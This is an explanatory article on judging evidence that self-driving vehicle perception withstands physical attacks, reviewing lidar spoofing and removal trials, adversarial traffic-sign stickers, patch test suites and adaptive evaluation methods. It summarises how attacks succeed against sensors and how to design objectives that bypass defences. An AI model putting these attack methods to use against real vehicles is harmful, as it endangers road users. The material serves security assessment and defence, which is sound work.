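# Evidence for claims that vehicle perception withstands physical attacks

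## What is being claimed, and what counts as evidence

An automated vehicle steers and brakes using its perception system, the sensors and software that turn camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects, lanes and signs. A physical attack interferes with that system from outside the vehicle, without breaking into its computers. An attacker might stick a printed pattern on a sign, leave an oddly shaped object by the road or fire a laser at a sensor. The research literature on such attacks is large. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) selected 121 papers for close study in *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones. Developers who want to run vehicles without drivers may therefore have to argue that such an attack cannot cause a crash. Their evidence can range from staged attacks on real vehicles to mathematical proofs and audits of company procedures.

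### From the sensors to the brakes

A driverless shuttle that runs at up to 20 km/h on a fixed route through a business park might carry cameras, a lidar and a radar. Software can read signs, traffic lights and lane markings from the camera images, but it has to infer distance. The lidar fires laser pulses and times the echoes to build a cloud of points that gives the distance and shape of surfaces. The radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is coarse, but it measures speed directly and works well in fog.

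*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how a vehicle processes sensor data. Software filters the raw data, aligns the sensors in time and space and often fuses their outputs. Detection models then find and classify objects. Tracking links detections across frames, so that a car detected in one frame and again a tenth of a second later counts as a single object with a position and a speed. Prediction estimates where each object will go, planning picks a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering and braking. Some newer designs merge these steps. In *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) see a trend towards networks in which camera input may dictate the vehicle's behaviour directly, which leaves an assessor fewer intermediate steps to inspect.

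In the step-by-step design, each stage, including tracking, can absorb an error or enlarge it. Trackers tolerate an occasional missed detection, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so an attack that hides a car for a frame or two may have no effect. But when the same researchers changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second in recorded driving data, the tracker discarded the car's history, which the prediction stage needed.

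An example for the shuttle, with invented but plausible numbers, shows why a component-level result, such as the share of frames in which a detector misses a car, is a poor guide to the system-level result, which is whether the vehicle stops. At 20 km/h the shuttle covers about 5.6 metres a second. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared after a half-second delay, it needs roughly 8 metres to stop. Suppose the lidar scans ten times a second and can first detect a stationary car at 40 metres. The software then gets about 58 chances to detect the car in time. Suppose also that the shuttle brakes as soon as the tracker accepts an object, which takes three detections in a row, and that misses in different scans are independent. An attack that hides the car in half of the scans then causes a collision in fewer than 1 approach in 100. At 70% of scans the figure is about 1 in 3, and at 90% it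 is about 19 in 20. These figures should not be applied to an actual vehicle, because real misses cluster: a pattern that works from one angle tends to work in the next frame too.

A vehicle can also detect an obstacle and still hit it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that was following a long articulated bus. Its sensors detected the rear half of the bus, but its tracking software ignored that half and relied on the front half instead, and the robotaxi drove into the bus. No attacker was involved, and the robotaxi would have passed a test of detection alone.

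### Where attacks enter

*Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates indirect attacks, which change the scene, from direct attacks, which inject a signal into the sensor. A poster is an indirect attack that affects every passing vehicle with nobody there to operate it. Aiming a laser at a lidar is a direct attack, and somebody has to keep the laser on target. The main classes below follow the surveys by Zhang and colleagues and by Gupta and Passerone.

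| Class | What the attacker does | One effect |
|---|---|---|
| Altered signs and patches | Fixes a printed pattern to a sign, a vehicle or the road surface | A camera detector misses a stop sign |
| Shaped objects | Places an object whose form misleads the detection models | Camera and lidar detectors both miss the object |
| Projected or injected light | Throws light onto a sign or into a camera | A 30 km/h sign under reflected sunlight registers as 80 km/h |
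| Lidar spoofing | Fires laser pulses timed to pass for the lidar's own echoes | A vehicle that does not exist appears ahead, or a real one vanishes |
| Radar spoofing | Transmits a copy of the radar's waveform | An object appears at a false position |
| Blinding | Floods a sensor with light or radio energy | The radar loses real objects |

All of these attacks enter at the first stage and do harm only if their effects survive the later ones. The conditions for success are often hard to meet. Zhang and colleagues judge that placing a false object within 5 metres of a modern lidar remains difficult, because a spoofer has to imitate the dense points that nearby objects return. A false vehicle further away is easier to create, and if it appears to move, the prediction stage may forecast that it will enter the victim's path and so trigger hard braking.

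### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case. In Koopman and Widen's summary, the autonomous vehicle safety standard UL 4600 defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The rules for fully driverless vehicles that a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026 also build on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

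A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* (Rhodes, Boland and colleagues, 2010) defines a claim as a statement about the system that somebody can evaluate for truth. Evidence is information that supports a claim, such as test results, formal analyses or inspection records, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The paper's worked example is a cash machine that must not allow unauthorised access to a bank account. No single test establishes that, so an engineer would split it into smaller claims, such as ones about the card, the PIN and the network link, until each is small enough to test.

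People tend to skip the argument. Ten thousand photographs in which a detector found every parked car are evidence about the shuttle only if there is reason to think that the shuttle's detector, camera and surroundings are similar enough to those in the test. If the laboratory used an older camera, that is a defeater, meaning a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. No formula determines when the evidence is sufficient. Rhodes and colleagues expect the decision to rest on some mixture of objective measures and expert opinion.

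### Turning "robust" into something testable

A developer's claim that "our perception is robust" is close to useless in a safety case. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that one successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation shows that an arbitrary system is secure, because it may have a weakness nobody has found yet. So if "robust" means proof against everything, testing cannot establish it. If it means something milder, nobody knows what would refute it. When the test vehicle hits the dummy car, the developer can answer that the laser was unreasonably powerful or the light unusually bad, and the claim doesn't specify whether it covers those conditions.

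Herley does leave a way forward. People can observe whether a system meets stated goals, and a claim that certain measures are enough to stop a certain attacker is one that a single counterexample can overturn. A resilience claim in this sense names the attacker, the attacker's limits, the operating conditions and the harm. For the shuttle it reads:

> An attacker with printed material and one lidar spoofer cannot make the shuttle hit a stationary car while the shuttle is driving on its approved route at up to 20 km/h, in daylight and dry weather.

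An attacker model defines the word "attacker" by setting out the attacker's knowledge, equipment, access and aims. This attacker aims to cause a collision, knows the shuttle's design, including its defences, and can practise on sensors of the same type. The attacker may attach printed sheets to the road, roadside surfaces or the stationary car, and may operate the spoofer from the roadside, but cannot open the shuttle or alter its software.

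Stationary cars are a fair test because automated vehicles have trouble with them even without an attack. Koopman and Widen cite numerous reports of one driving automation system colliding with stopped vehicles. Radar may help less than hoped, because automotive radar software commonly discounts echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges and signposts.

The claim does not cover pedestrians, night driving, a second spoofer, a blinded camera or needless stopping. Needless stopping matters because a shuttle that stops whenever it is uncertain could satisfy the claim and still cause trouble. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that immobilised themselves to avoid a crash and so obstructed emergency crews. An attacker with two spoofers is, in Herley's terms, outside the model, so the claim would remain true even if that attack hurt passengers. The safety case therefore also has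 to justify the claim's limits, for example by showing what the equipment costs and how easily a person can use it unnoticed at the roadside.

Even this narrow claim is easier to refute than to support. One staged collision within the limits refutes it, but after a hundred failed attempts, another with a different poster might still work. Failed attempts are stronger evidence when the testers tried harder and searched more of the space of possible attacks.

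### Why an attacker differs from bad luck

Much of safety engineering deals with faults that occur by chance, for which averages are informative. Suppose a fleet of shuttles passes stationary cars a million times without hitting one. If the passes are independent, then by a standard rule the collision rate under the same conditions is below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. This bound is useful for ordinary traffic, but it gives almost no information about a poster that somebody designs next month to fool the shuttles' perception, because no such poster stood beside the road during any of the passes.

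Computer security researchers have long distinguished random errors from those caused by an opponent. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, compared designing against a hostile opponent to programming a machine that gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in the foreword to *Security Engineering*, contrasted this with "Murphy's computer", on which errors are random.

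Let *A* be the set of attacks within the stated limits, and let P(hit | *a*) be the probability that the shuttle hits the car when the attacker uses attack *a*, with lighting, sensor noise and errors of aim left to chance. Fleet records give an estimate of the probability of a hit averaged over ordinary traffic. The resilience claim concerns the largest value of P(hit | *a*) over every *a* in *A*. In practice, "cannot" means that this largest value is below some small stated number. The probability of a hit can be low on average but high for a particular attack, and the attacker needs to find only one such attack. The attacker can then reuse it on every vehicle that runs the same software, whereas random faults seldom repeat in this way.

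Chance still affects whether an attack succeeds. Zhang and colleagues found across the literature that weather, noise and ignorance of the victim's exact set-up all reduce an attacker's precision. Several attacks that look reliable in simulation have uncertain success on the road. A tester therefore has to search for the worst attack, then repeat it enough times to learn how often it works.

### Five questions to put to any evidence

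1. Was the tested thing the deployed thing? Only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues tabulated were up against fused sensors, so most of that literature concerns simpler machines than the shuttle. Small design choices matter as well. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, does not predict the motion of objects that barely move, which would defeat one published attack that relies on a false prediction for a parked car.

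2. Was the attacker as strong as claimed? Published attacks sometimes assume too much, such as access to the victim's own lidar data. Evidence for a defence tends to err in the other direction. Curran and colleagues complain that researchers often treat defences as an afterthought and under-evaluate them. The shuttle's claim grants the attacker knowledge of its defences, so a test with last year's posters, designed against some other system, falls short of it.

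3. Did anyone measure the harm at system level? Curran and colleagues found no common practice here: some studies stop at a misclassified image, and few establish whether the vehicle would do anything dangerous. For the shuttle, the measure is whether it hits the car.

4. Does this evidence fail together with other evidence? If camera and lidar each miss a car once in 1,000 approaches, independence would put a joint miss at one in a million. A single object that defeats both is a common-cause failure, one event that makes supposedly independent channels fail together, and it makes that multiplication worthless. Evidence has the same weakness. Two studies that share a simulator share its mistakes about how lidar behaves.

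5. How long does it stay valid? Dede, Hamon and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, recommend repeating robustness assessments throughout a system's life, because manufacturers update the models and retraining can change their behaviour. Attackers also improve while the vehicle stays the same. A test report on the shuttle should therefore name the software version and the date, and the safety case should state which changes, in the vehicle or in known attacks, would require a new test.

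## Penetration tests and red-team exercises on real sensors and vehicles

The most direct way to challenge the claim that the shuttle withstands attacks is to pay skilled people to attack it. They get a shuttle, a closed road, equipment and a few weeks to try to make the shuttle hit a parked car. Security engineers have long run exercises like this on computer networks, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

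NIST, the US standards institute, defines penetration testing in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) as mimicking real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. Testers look for exploitable weaknesses within the scope and period the client sets. A red-team exercise starts from a harm and lets the testers pursue it by any permitted route. *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's guide to testing financial firms, explains that a penetration test often examines one system in isolation, so it cannot show how an organisation's people, procedures and technology would cope together with a determined attacker. In the bank's version of a red-team exercise, the defending staff do not know that it is happening, and nobody passes or fails.

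For the shuttle, a penetration test might check whether a team with printed sheets and one lidar spoofer can hide a parked car from the perception system. A red team would have to make the shuttle hit the car, and could use other tools, such as a mirror. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes outdoor trials of mirrors against a roof-mounted lidar, in which one set-up hid a traffic cone and another made the lidar detect an obstacle that was not there. A crash caused by a mirror would not disprove a resilience claim that covers only printed material and a spoofer, but it would show the developer that the claim leaves out an attack it should cover. A red-team exercise is harder to keep secret on a shuttle than at a bank, because someone who knows about the test has to stand by the emergency stop.

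### How a test runs

NIST divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers return from attack to discovery because they learn something about the target from each attempt. On a vehicle, the attack phase can start with a single sensor on a bench, then move to a stationary vehicle and finally to a track, with cost and risk rising at each step.

Before testing starts, the developer and the testers agree on the attacker's knowledge and equipment, the software version and the conditions for abandoning a run. They also define a successful attack, which for the shuttle could be contact with a dummy car. Without that definition, they could disagree afterwards about whether a stop 10 centimetres short of the dummy counts.

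In a bench test of one sensor, the lidar sits indoors, facing a wall a few metres away, while a spoofer fires at it. The test is easy to repeat. It shows whether the physical effect exists and how it changes with distance and angle, but not what a vehicle using the lidar would do.

In the stationary-vehicle test, the sensor is mounted at its real height, behind its real cover, and connected to the shuttle's own software. Sunlight and stray reflections can also affect it. The testers can check whether the parked car disappears from the object list, and whether the other sensors keep it there.

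In a moving test on a track, the attack has to keep working while the distance and angle change. Often a person drives and the software only records, which gives a component-level result at a realistic speed. A system-level result requires the software to control the brakes, and testers then tend to use soft targets and low speeds.

The testers report what they found, the developer fixes it, and the testers retest the vehicle. They should repeat the attack that worked and then vary it, because an update may block one poster but not similar ones. They should also check ordinary driving, because the update may make a shuttle brake for shadows.

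### Lidar tests, from one metre to 110

Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues reported bench tests of a Mobileye driver-assistance camera and an ibeo lidar in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015). They used cheap parts and no knowledge of how the sensors worked internally. They shone various lights at the camera from 0.5 to 2 metres away. A laser blinded part of the image, and in some trials the camera's automatic exposure never recovered. The lidar faced a real wall 1 metre away, and the team made copies of it appear at roughly 40, 50 and 70 metres. The lidar's tracking software classed one copy as a large unknown object, but gave it three different identities in less than half a second.

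Petit and colleagues acknowledge that they ran all their experiments indoors, did no range tests on the lidar, and could not place a false object nearer than 20 metres. They still expected similar results outdoors, but nearly ten years passed before anyone tested that prediction at road speed.

Most lidar spoofing research had relied on a single product, the Velodyne VLP-16, before Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine lidars in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. Their improved spoofer could place more than 6,000 false points, against about 200 in earlier work, but the VLP-16 was the only one of the nine on which they could draw a chosen shape. To make a car-shaped object appear, an attacker has to time each pulse to match the lidar's scan. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or use pulse fingerprinting, a pattern in the pulses that helps the sensor recognise its own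 echoes.

Hiding real objects was harder to prevent. A stream of rapid pulses needs no such timing, and it erased points over an area big enough for five cars, even on some newer lidars. This half of the result matters more for the shuttle's claim, which is about a real car that the shuttle fails to avoid. Spoofing can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) raised the success rate of such attacks by varying the pattern of false points over time. The improvement came in urban areas and indoor spaces, where earlier spoofing often failed. Their defence, which uses ordinary motion sensors, detected the attack and reduced the error in position.

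In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested the removal attack on a private road. Earlier attempts on approaching vehicles had managed 5 km/h at most. The team built a device that found a lidar from 110 metres away and kept its lasers aimed at it. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane, with the device 10 metres from the pedestrian. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h.

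The table gives the results at 60 km/h for two newer lidars. The Hesai has pulse fingerprinting, so the team used a modified attack on it. "Missed without attack" is the share of cases in which the detection software failed to find the pedestrian while the spoofer was off.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: missed without attack | Livox Horizon: attack success | Hesai AT128: missed without attack | Hesai AT128: attack success |
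|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

With the Livox lidar, the software always detected the pedestrian between 20 and 30 metres when the spoofer was off, and almost never when it was on. The braking distance at 60 km/h is about 20 metres, excluding reaction time, so a vehicle that relied on this lidar alone would probably have started braking too late.

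The Hesai figures are much harder to interpret. At the same distance, the attack's reported success rate was 50%, but the software missed the pedestrian 51% of the time with no attack. Within 10 metres, the success rate is lower than the ordinary miss rate. Either the attack helped the software or the two columns do not measure the same thing, and an assessor would have to find out which. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop at short range to their device, which sometimes failed to detect the lidar's pulses, and they expect better equipment to fix this. On the bench, with the spoofer 2 metres away, the same attack had removed every point in the target area.

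No vehicle drove itself at 60 km/h. To test automated driving, the team used a different vehicle, a small development platform with an older Velodyne lidar, running the open-source driving system Autoware. It stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into the car at 5 km/h when attacked. In a separate trial at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. These are system-level results, but the paper does not give the number of runs.

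The fast test and the crash involved different vehicles, lidars and detection software, so the two experiments together don't show that the attack can crash a driverless car at 60 km/h. Sato and colleagues consider that very likely, and they may be right, but they also allow that commercial robotaxis may have countermeasures. Cameras or radar might have caught what the lidar missed. Whether an attacker could deceive those sensors at the same time is a question for redundancy analysis.

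### Traffic signs and commercial cars

A commercial car is a more realistic target than a research platform, but it is harder to test because the testers cannot inspect its internal workings. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of a production car in real driving. That result alone does not show that cars in general are vulnerable.

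In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested that conclusion on four recent car models from popular US brands. They chose three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from detection, and designed each one against two openly available detection models. In a transfer attack like this, the attacker works on a substitute and hopes the result carries over to the real target. On sunny afternoons, the team drove each car at 5 mph across a rooftop car park, past stop signs or 25 mph signs depending on which it could recognise. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to react to it.

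The team tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, running each three times. The attack worked in only two combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car, and in those it worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. One of the three attacks had previously fooled an unidentified commercial vehicle, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

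The 6.67% figure understates the danger because it averages in attacks that no sensible attacker would choose. An attacker who wants that one car to miss a stop sign will use a sticker that works, and two of the six stickers worked in all three of their runs. One of those two had transferred less than 20% of the time in its original paper, so the production car was more vulnerable to it than the research models had been.

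### Why the other attacks failed

Part of the explanation is that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is out of view. Wang and colleagues parked each car, put a sign in view for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Tracking software typically keeps an object in memory for no more than about 3 seconds, but these three kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

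Such a memory changes the arithmetic of an attack. Suppose the camera gets *n* separate chances to detect a sign, and the sticker hides the sign with probability *p* each time. If the chances are independent, then

- the sign stays hidden throughout with probability *p*ⁿ
- a false sign, which needs to appear only once, registers with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an attack has a 90% chance of succeeding on each of 20 independent detections, a hidden sign stays hidden throughout about 12% of the time, while a false sign is almost certain to register at least once. Real detections are not independent, which makes hiding a sign easier than this calculation suggests, but the gap between the two attacks is large. When Wang and colleagues rescored published attacks to account for the car's memory of earlier detections, some success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers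 with full knowledge of the model. The same memory makes a false sign more dangerous, and the team did not try false signs on the four cars.

Memory cannot fully explain these results, though, because the only car the stickers fooled had it, and the only car without it resisted all six attacks. Some of the attacks must have failed for another reason, and the obvious candidate is poor transfer between models. A sticker designed against an open model exploits that model's particular mistakes, and a manufacturer's camera and software may make different ones.

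If that is the cause, the failures are weak evidence of resilience, because nobody designed a sticker for these cars. An attacker could rent the car, watch its display and adjust the sticker until the sign disappeared from it. That would be an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, and the shuttle's attacker model allows for it.

The sample is also small. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. They counted all sales of five brands, assuming that every model in a brand would behave alike, although they tested just one model from each of four of those brands. They also ran each combination only three times, which they acknowledge is very few, although earlier studies of commercial cars used one run.

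### Small research vehicles

Small robots avoid some of these practical limits because they are cheap and slow, and a collision breaks nothing important. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran ten trials of each attack on robots that followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second using one camera. Each trial consisted of 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds of attack. Few full-size tests have controls as good as theirs, which included ten runs with no attack and sham runs in which the team acted out an attack without interfering.

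Most of the attacks assume an intruder who is already in the robot's software, so they are not physical attacks. The exception used a projector to cast false lane lines onto the track. It shifted the steering by an average of 0.27 on the software's own scale, compared with 0.72 when the intruder overwrote the steering commands directly. The projector clearly had an effect, but the steering measurement is not enough to determine whether the robot left its lane.

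*Beyond Crash* (2026) tested whether an attacker can hijack a moving vehicle. A screen on one model car displayed patterns to a second model car, whose camera sent images to a driving model on a server. The team tried the attack in two indoor settings with different floors, lighting and track layouts.

Experiments like these can show that an effect survives a real camera, real motion and real delays. They are weak evidence about the shuttle, which has three types of sensor and travels at up to 5.6 metres per second. Nguyen and colleagues found that above 3 metres per second their robots' normal steering became so unsteady that an attack's effects were hard to detect.

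### What a success proves and a failure does not

If the shuttle hits the dummy car during a test, the collision refutes the claim provided that the attack caused it and stayed within the claim's limits. Control runs with the spoofer off show whether the attack was the cause. If the shuttle also hits the dummy car in those runs, it has a separate fault that is more urgent for the developer to fix.

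Repeated runs also matter, because a claim that an attack "cannot" succeed still allows a small chance of a hit, say 1 in 1,000. An attack with exactly that chance will hit at least once in 100 runs about 10% of the time, so a single hit in 100 runs is suggestive but not conclusive evidence against the claim. Three hits in three runs refute it beyond reasonable doubt.

A failed attack supports a much weaker conclusion than a successful one. If an attack fails in all *n* independent runs, its true success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) with 95% confidence.

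| Failed runs, with no successes | Success rate that the runs cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 3 | up to 63% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 30 | up to 10% |
| 299 | up to 1% |

Each of the 28 combinations that failed on the commercial cars could therefore include an attack that works more than half the time. Even 299 failures would cover only one poster in one place, in one set of light and weather conditions, whereas the resilience claim is about the worst attack available.

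The failures show only that this team, with this budget and in these weeks, did not beat this version of the software. How much that is worth depends on how good the team was, and lidar research gives some idea of how quickly the result can change. The 2023 removal attack could erase at most about 20% of the points from two lidars with pulse fingerprinting, so a test report based on that attack could have credited both sensors with good resistance. In the later study, Sato and colleagues used the same kind of laser with a different pulse pattern and removed at least 96% of the points from the same two unchanged lidars.

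Failed attacks seldom become papers, so the published literature shows what can go wrong better than it shows how often attackers give up. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), which reviews ten published attacks on vehicle electronics rather than perception, notes that all ten succeeded and that its sample therefore lacks designs that would have resisted. A developer's own test reports could fill part of that gap if they include failed attempts.

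### What the report should contain

"No successful attacks found" could describe the result of six months of work by specialists or an afternoon of testing with a laser pointer. To tell which, the assessor needs at least the following details.

| Detail | What the assessor can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Attacker knowledge | Whether the testers had the design documents, the model and a spare sensor, as the claim allows |
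| People, days and equipment | How the effort compares with what a real attacker could afford |
| Every attack tried, including those dropped early | How widely the team searched, and why it gave up on each idea |
| Runs per attack, and runs without an attack | How far chance or ordinary errors could explain the result |
| Definition of success | Whether the figure counts missed frames, missing objects or collisions |
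| Software, firmware and sensor versions | Whether the tested shuttle is the one in service |
| Weather, light, speed and distances | Whether the test covered the operating conditions in the claim |

Test reports usually give too little space to the reasons an attack failed. A spoofing attack that fails because the lidar rejects the false pulses is evidence that the shuttle can resist it. A failure caused by a slow motor in the aiming rig is not, because an attacker with more money could buy a faster one.

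Test reports can easily omit the versions tested. Wang and colleagues list five candidate models but, under an agreement with the manufacturers, do not reveal which four they tested. That is a reasonable condition for access, but an owner cannot tell from the paper which car missed the stop signs or whether an update has since fixed the problem.

Raw logs also help, if only because they let readers check the text. Nguyen and colleagues give the strength of one of their digital attacks as 1 in their method description, but the log excerpt they print shows 0.3. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, but readers could not have noticed it without the log.

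A useful report on the shuttle might read like this, with invented figures. Three testers worked for 25 days with full design documents and a spare lidar. They designed 14 posters and 5 spoofing attacks, and dropped 11 of the 19 after bench tests. They ran the other 8 on the track 30 times each, in daylight and dry weather, against a named software version. The shuttle never touched the dummy car. It stopped an average of 6 metres short with no attack and 1.5 metres short under the most effective spoofing attack.

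An assessor can act on these details. Thirty failures put each of the eight attacks individually below a success rate of about 10%, which is far from showing a rate below 1 in 1,000. The 11 discarded attacks need to be reconsidered, since a poster that has no effect indoors may work in sunlight. The stopping distances are the most worrying result, because the team had used up three-quarters of the margin when its time ran out. The natural next step is to pay for another month of testing, starting from the attack that came closest. The same details also help to score attacker effort in a risk rating, and an authority may ask for them where cybersecurity rules require testing.

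## Fixed robustness test suites and adaptive attacks

A developer may update the shuttle's software every month but cannot book a track and a team of attackers that often. The cheaper substitute is a fixed robustness suite, a frozen set of attacked inputs with a scoring rule and a pass mark. The inputs could be photographs of parked cars with printed patches on them. An engineer runs the new software on the photographs overnight. If the pass mark is 95% and the software finds the car in 96% of the photographs, the update passes.

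Anyone with the files can rerun a fixed test suite and get the same result, which is rarely true of two weeks of track testing. A buyer can also compare two detectors on identical images. Suites are most valuable for regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. If an update meant to improve night driving cuts the score from 96% to 88%, the developer finds out the next morning.

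An adaptive attack cannot be fixed in advance like a test suite, because it has to change whenever the shuttle's defences do. This becomes a problem when a safety case uses a suite score as evidence about adaptive attackers.

### REAP, a suite of patched signs

Early digital tests of patches often pasted a bright square onto a photograph without adjusting for angle or light. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) adjusts for both on 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs. It treats the patch as a flat sticker and uses reference points on the sign's outline to set its position and tilt. To match the lighting, it changes each patch pixel of brightness *P* to α*P* + β, where α adjusts the contrast and β the brightness. To choose between ways of drawing the patch, the team photographed 44 real signs with and without a printed patch and kept the methods whose results came closest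 to the photographs.

The attacker in the main experiment has complete knowledge of the detection model and makes one sticker for each class of sign, using five sample photographs. The table gives the share of signs that two detection models missed. In adversarial training, developers add attacked images to the training data to make the model more robust to them.

| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | DINO | DINO, adversarially trained |
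|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 3.1% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% | 3.8% | 32.0% | 1.8% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% | 6.1% | 35.4% | 1.2% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% | 13.9% | 62.8% | 3.6% |

Hingun and colleagues concluded that patches threaten road signs less than earlier work had suggested. Much of the difference comes from the less realistic images in earlier tests, which can make a detector look more vulnerable than it is. In a simpler version of the suite with 11 sign shapes, the small patch succeeded against the ordinary Faster R-CNN on 39% of signs. The rate rose to 73% when the team used artificial signs on random backgrounds, as many earlier studies had.

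REAP uses fixed photographs and a fixed method of drawing patches onto them, but the tester makes new patches for each detector, so it is already partly adaptive. The suite in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fixes the patches too. It contains 94,000 images with 94 patches made by 13 attack methods, and its main task is pedestrian detection. Zheng, Sun and colleagues designed the patches against 11 detection models that had no defence, then used them to compare 11 defences.

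### Fog and blur

Other suites contain natural corruptions. The best known, ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), applies 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, snow and motion blur, to ordinary photographs at five strengths. The fog is not tailored to a particular network's weaknesses, so average performance over many foggy images is a sensible estimate of how the network will do in fog, but a poor guide to how it will do under deliberate attack.

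Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the gap on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system made by Comma.ai. They tested a model that estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images, altering the pixels around that car in recorded driving video. At ranges up to 20 metres, random noise changed the estimate by an average of 0.30 metres. Auto-PGD, a method that adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the error, changed it by 34.45 metres, enough to make a car 15 metres away seem about 50 metres away. An engineer who had tested only with noise would have judged the model very stable. However, the larger figure overstates what the shuttle's attacker could do, because editing video files is easier than attaching paper to a bumper.

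### How an adaptive evaluation works

1. **State the defence.** The tester writes down every step between the sensor and the output under test, including filters and thresholds, and lists what the attacker may change. It pays to read the software itself. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, repeat earlier advice that people learn more from a defence's code than from a paper's imperfect description of it.

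2. **Write an objective that includes the defence.** The objective is the number that the attacker tries to increase. If it covers only the detector, the search may produce a patch that a filter then removes. One defence that Zheng and colleagues tested, LGS, smooths out areas where the pixels vary abruptly, because most patches look like that. They added a term to the objective that favoured smooth patches, and LGS became much easier to bypass.

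3. **Optimise over the expected viewing conditions.** A patch that works from one spot is little use against a moving vehicle. If *v* stands for the distance, angle and light, and *J*(*v*, *a*) for the attacker's objective against the whole defended system, the tester searches the permitted attacks *A* for the *a* that gives the highest average of *J*(*v*, *a*) over all the conditions *v*. This is close to the quantity in the resilience claim, the largest P(hit | *a*). *J* replaces the yes-or-no hit because a search makes no progress unless it can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

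4. **Check that the attack is not failing for technical reasons.** Most strong attacks follow the gradient, the direction of change in each pixel that increases the objective fastest. Some defences leave the model just as easy to fool but make its gradient useless, for instance by rounding pixel values. The search then wanders and the model looks robust. Researchers call this gradient masking, and Carlini and colleagues rank it, with related effects, as the most common reason for mistaken claims of robustness.

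5. **Report the strongest result.** An average can hide the attack that works, as the 6.67% figure did in the traffic-sign tests on commercial cars. The failed attacks and the effort behind them belong in the report too, as they do after a track test.

Writing the objective takes the most judgement, and one experiment shows how much can depend on it. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (October 2026) attacked BEVFormer, a model that merges images from six cameras into an overhead map and locates vehicles on it. They covered a simulated car in a printed pattern and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. The car scored 0.618 in normal paint.

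The obvious attack, a pattern designed to lower the model's detection scores, only reduced the score to 0.564. A pattern designed to disturb the whole overhead map was less effective, reducing it to 0.612. The target car occupies about 3% of the map, so the rest of the map outweighed the useful part of the gradient. When the team restricted the objective to the area around the car, the score fell to 0.191. A tester who stopped after the first two attempts would have wrongly concluded that the model was robust.

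Viewing conditions matter almost as much. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) built a simulator for testing such patterns. Their pattern completely hid a car from a fixed, raised camera in all nine kinds of weather they tried. When the camera circled at a distance, the detector scored 0.95, the same as with a random pattern. Another team's pattern lowered the score from that view to 0.49, so attacks can still work against a moving camera, but a result from one camera position does not carry over to a drive past.

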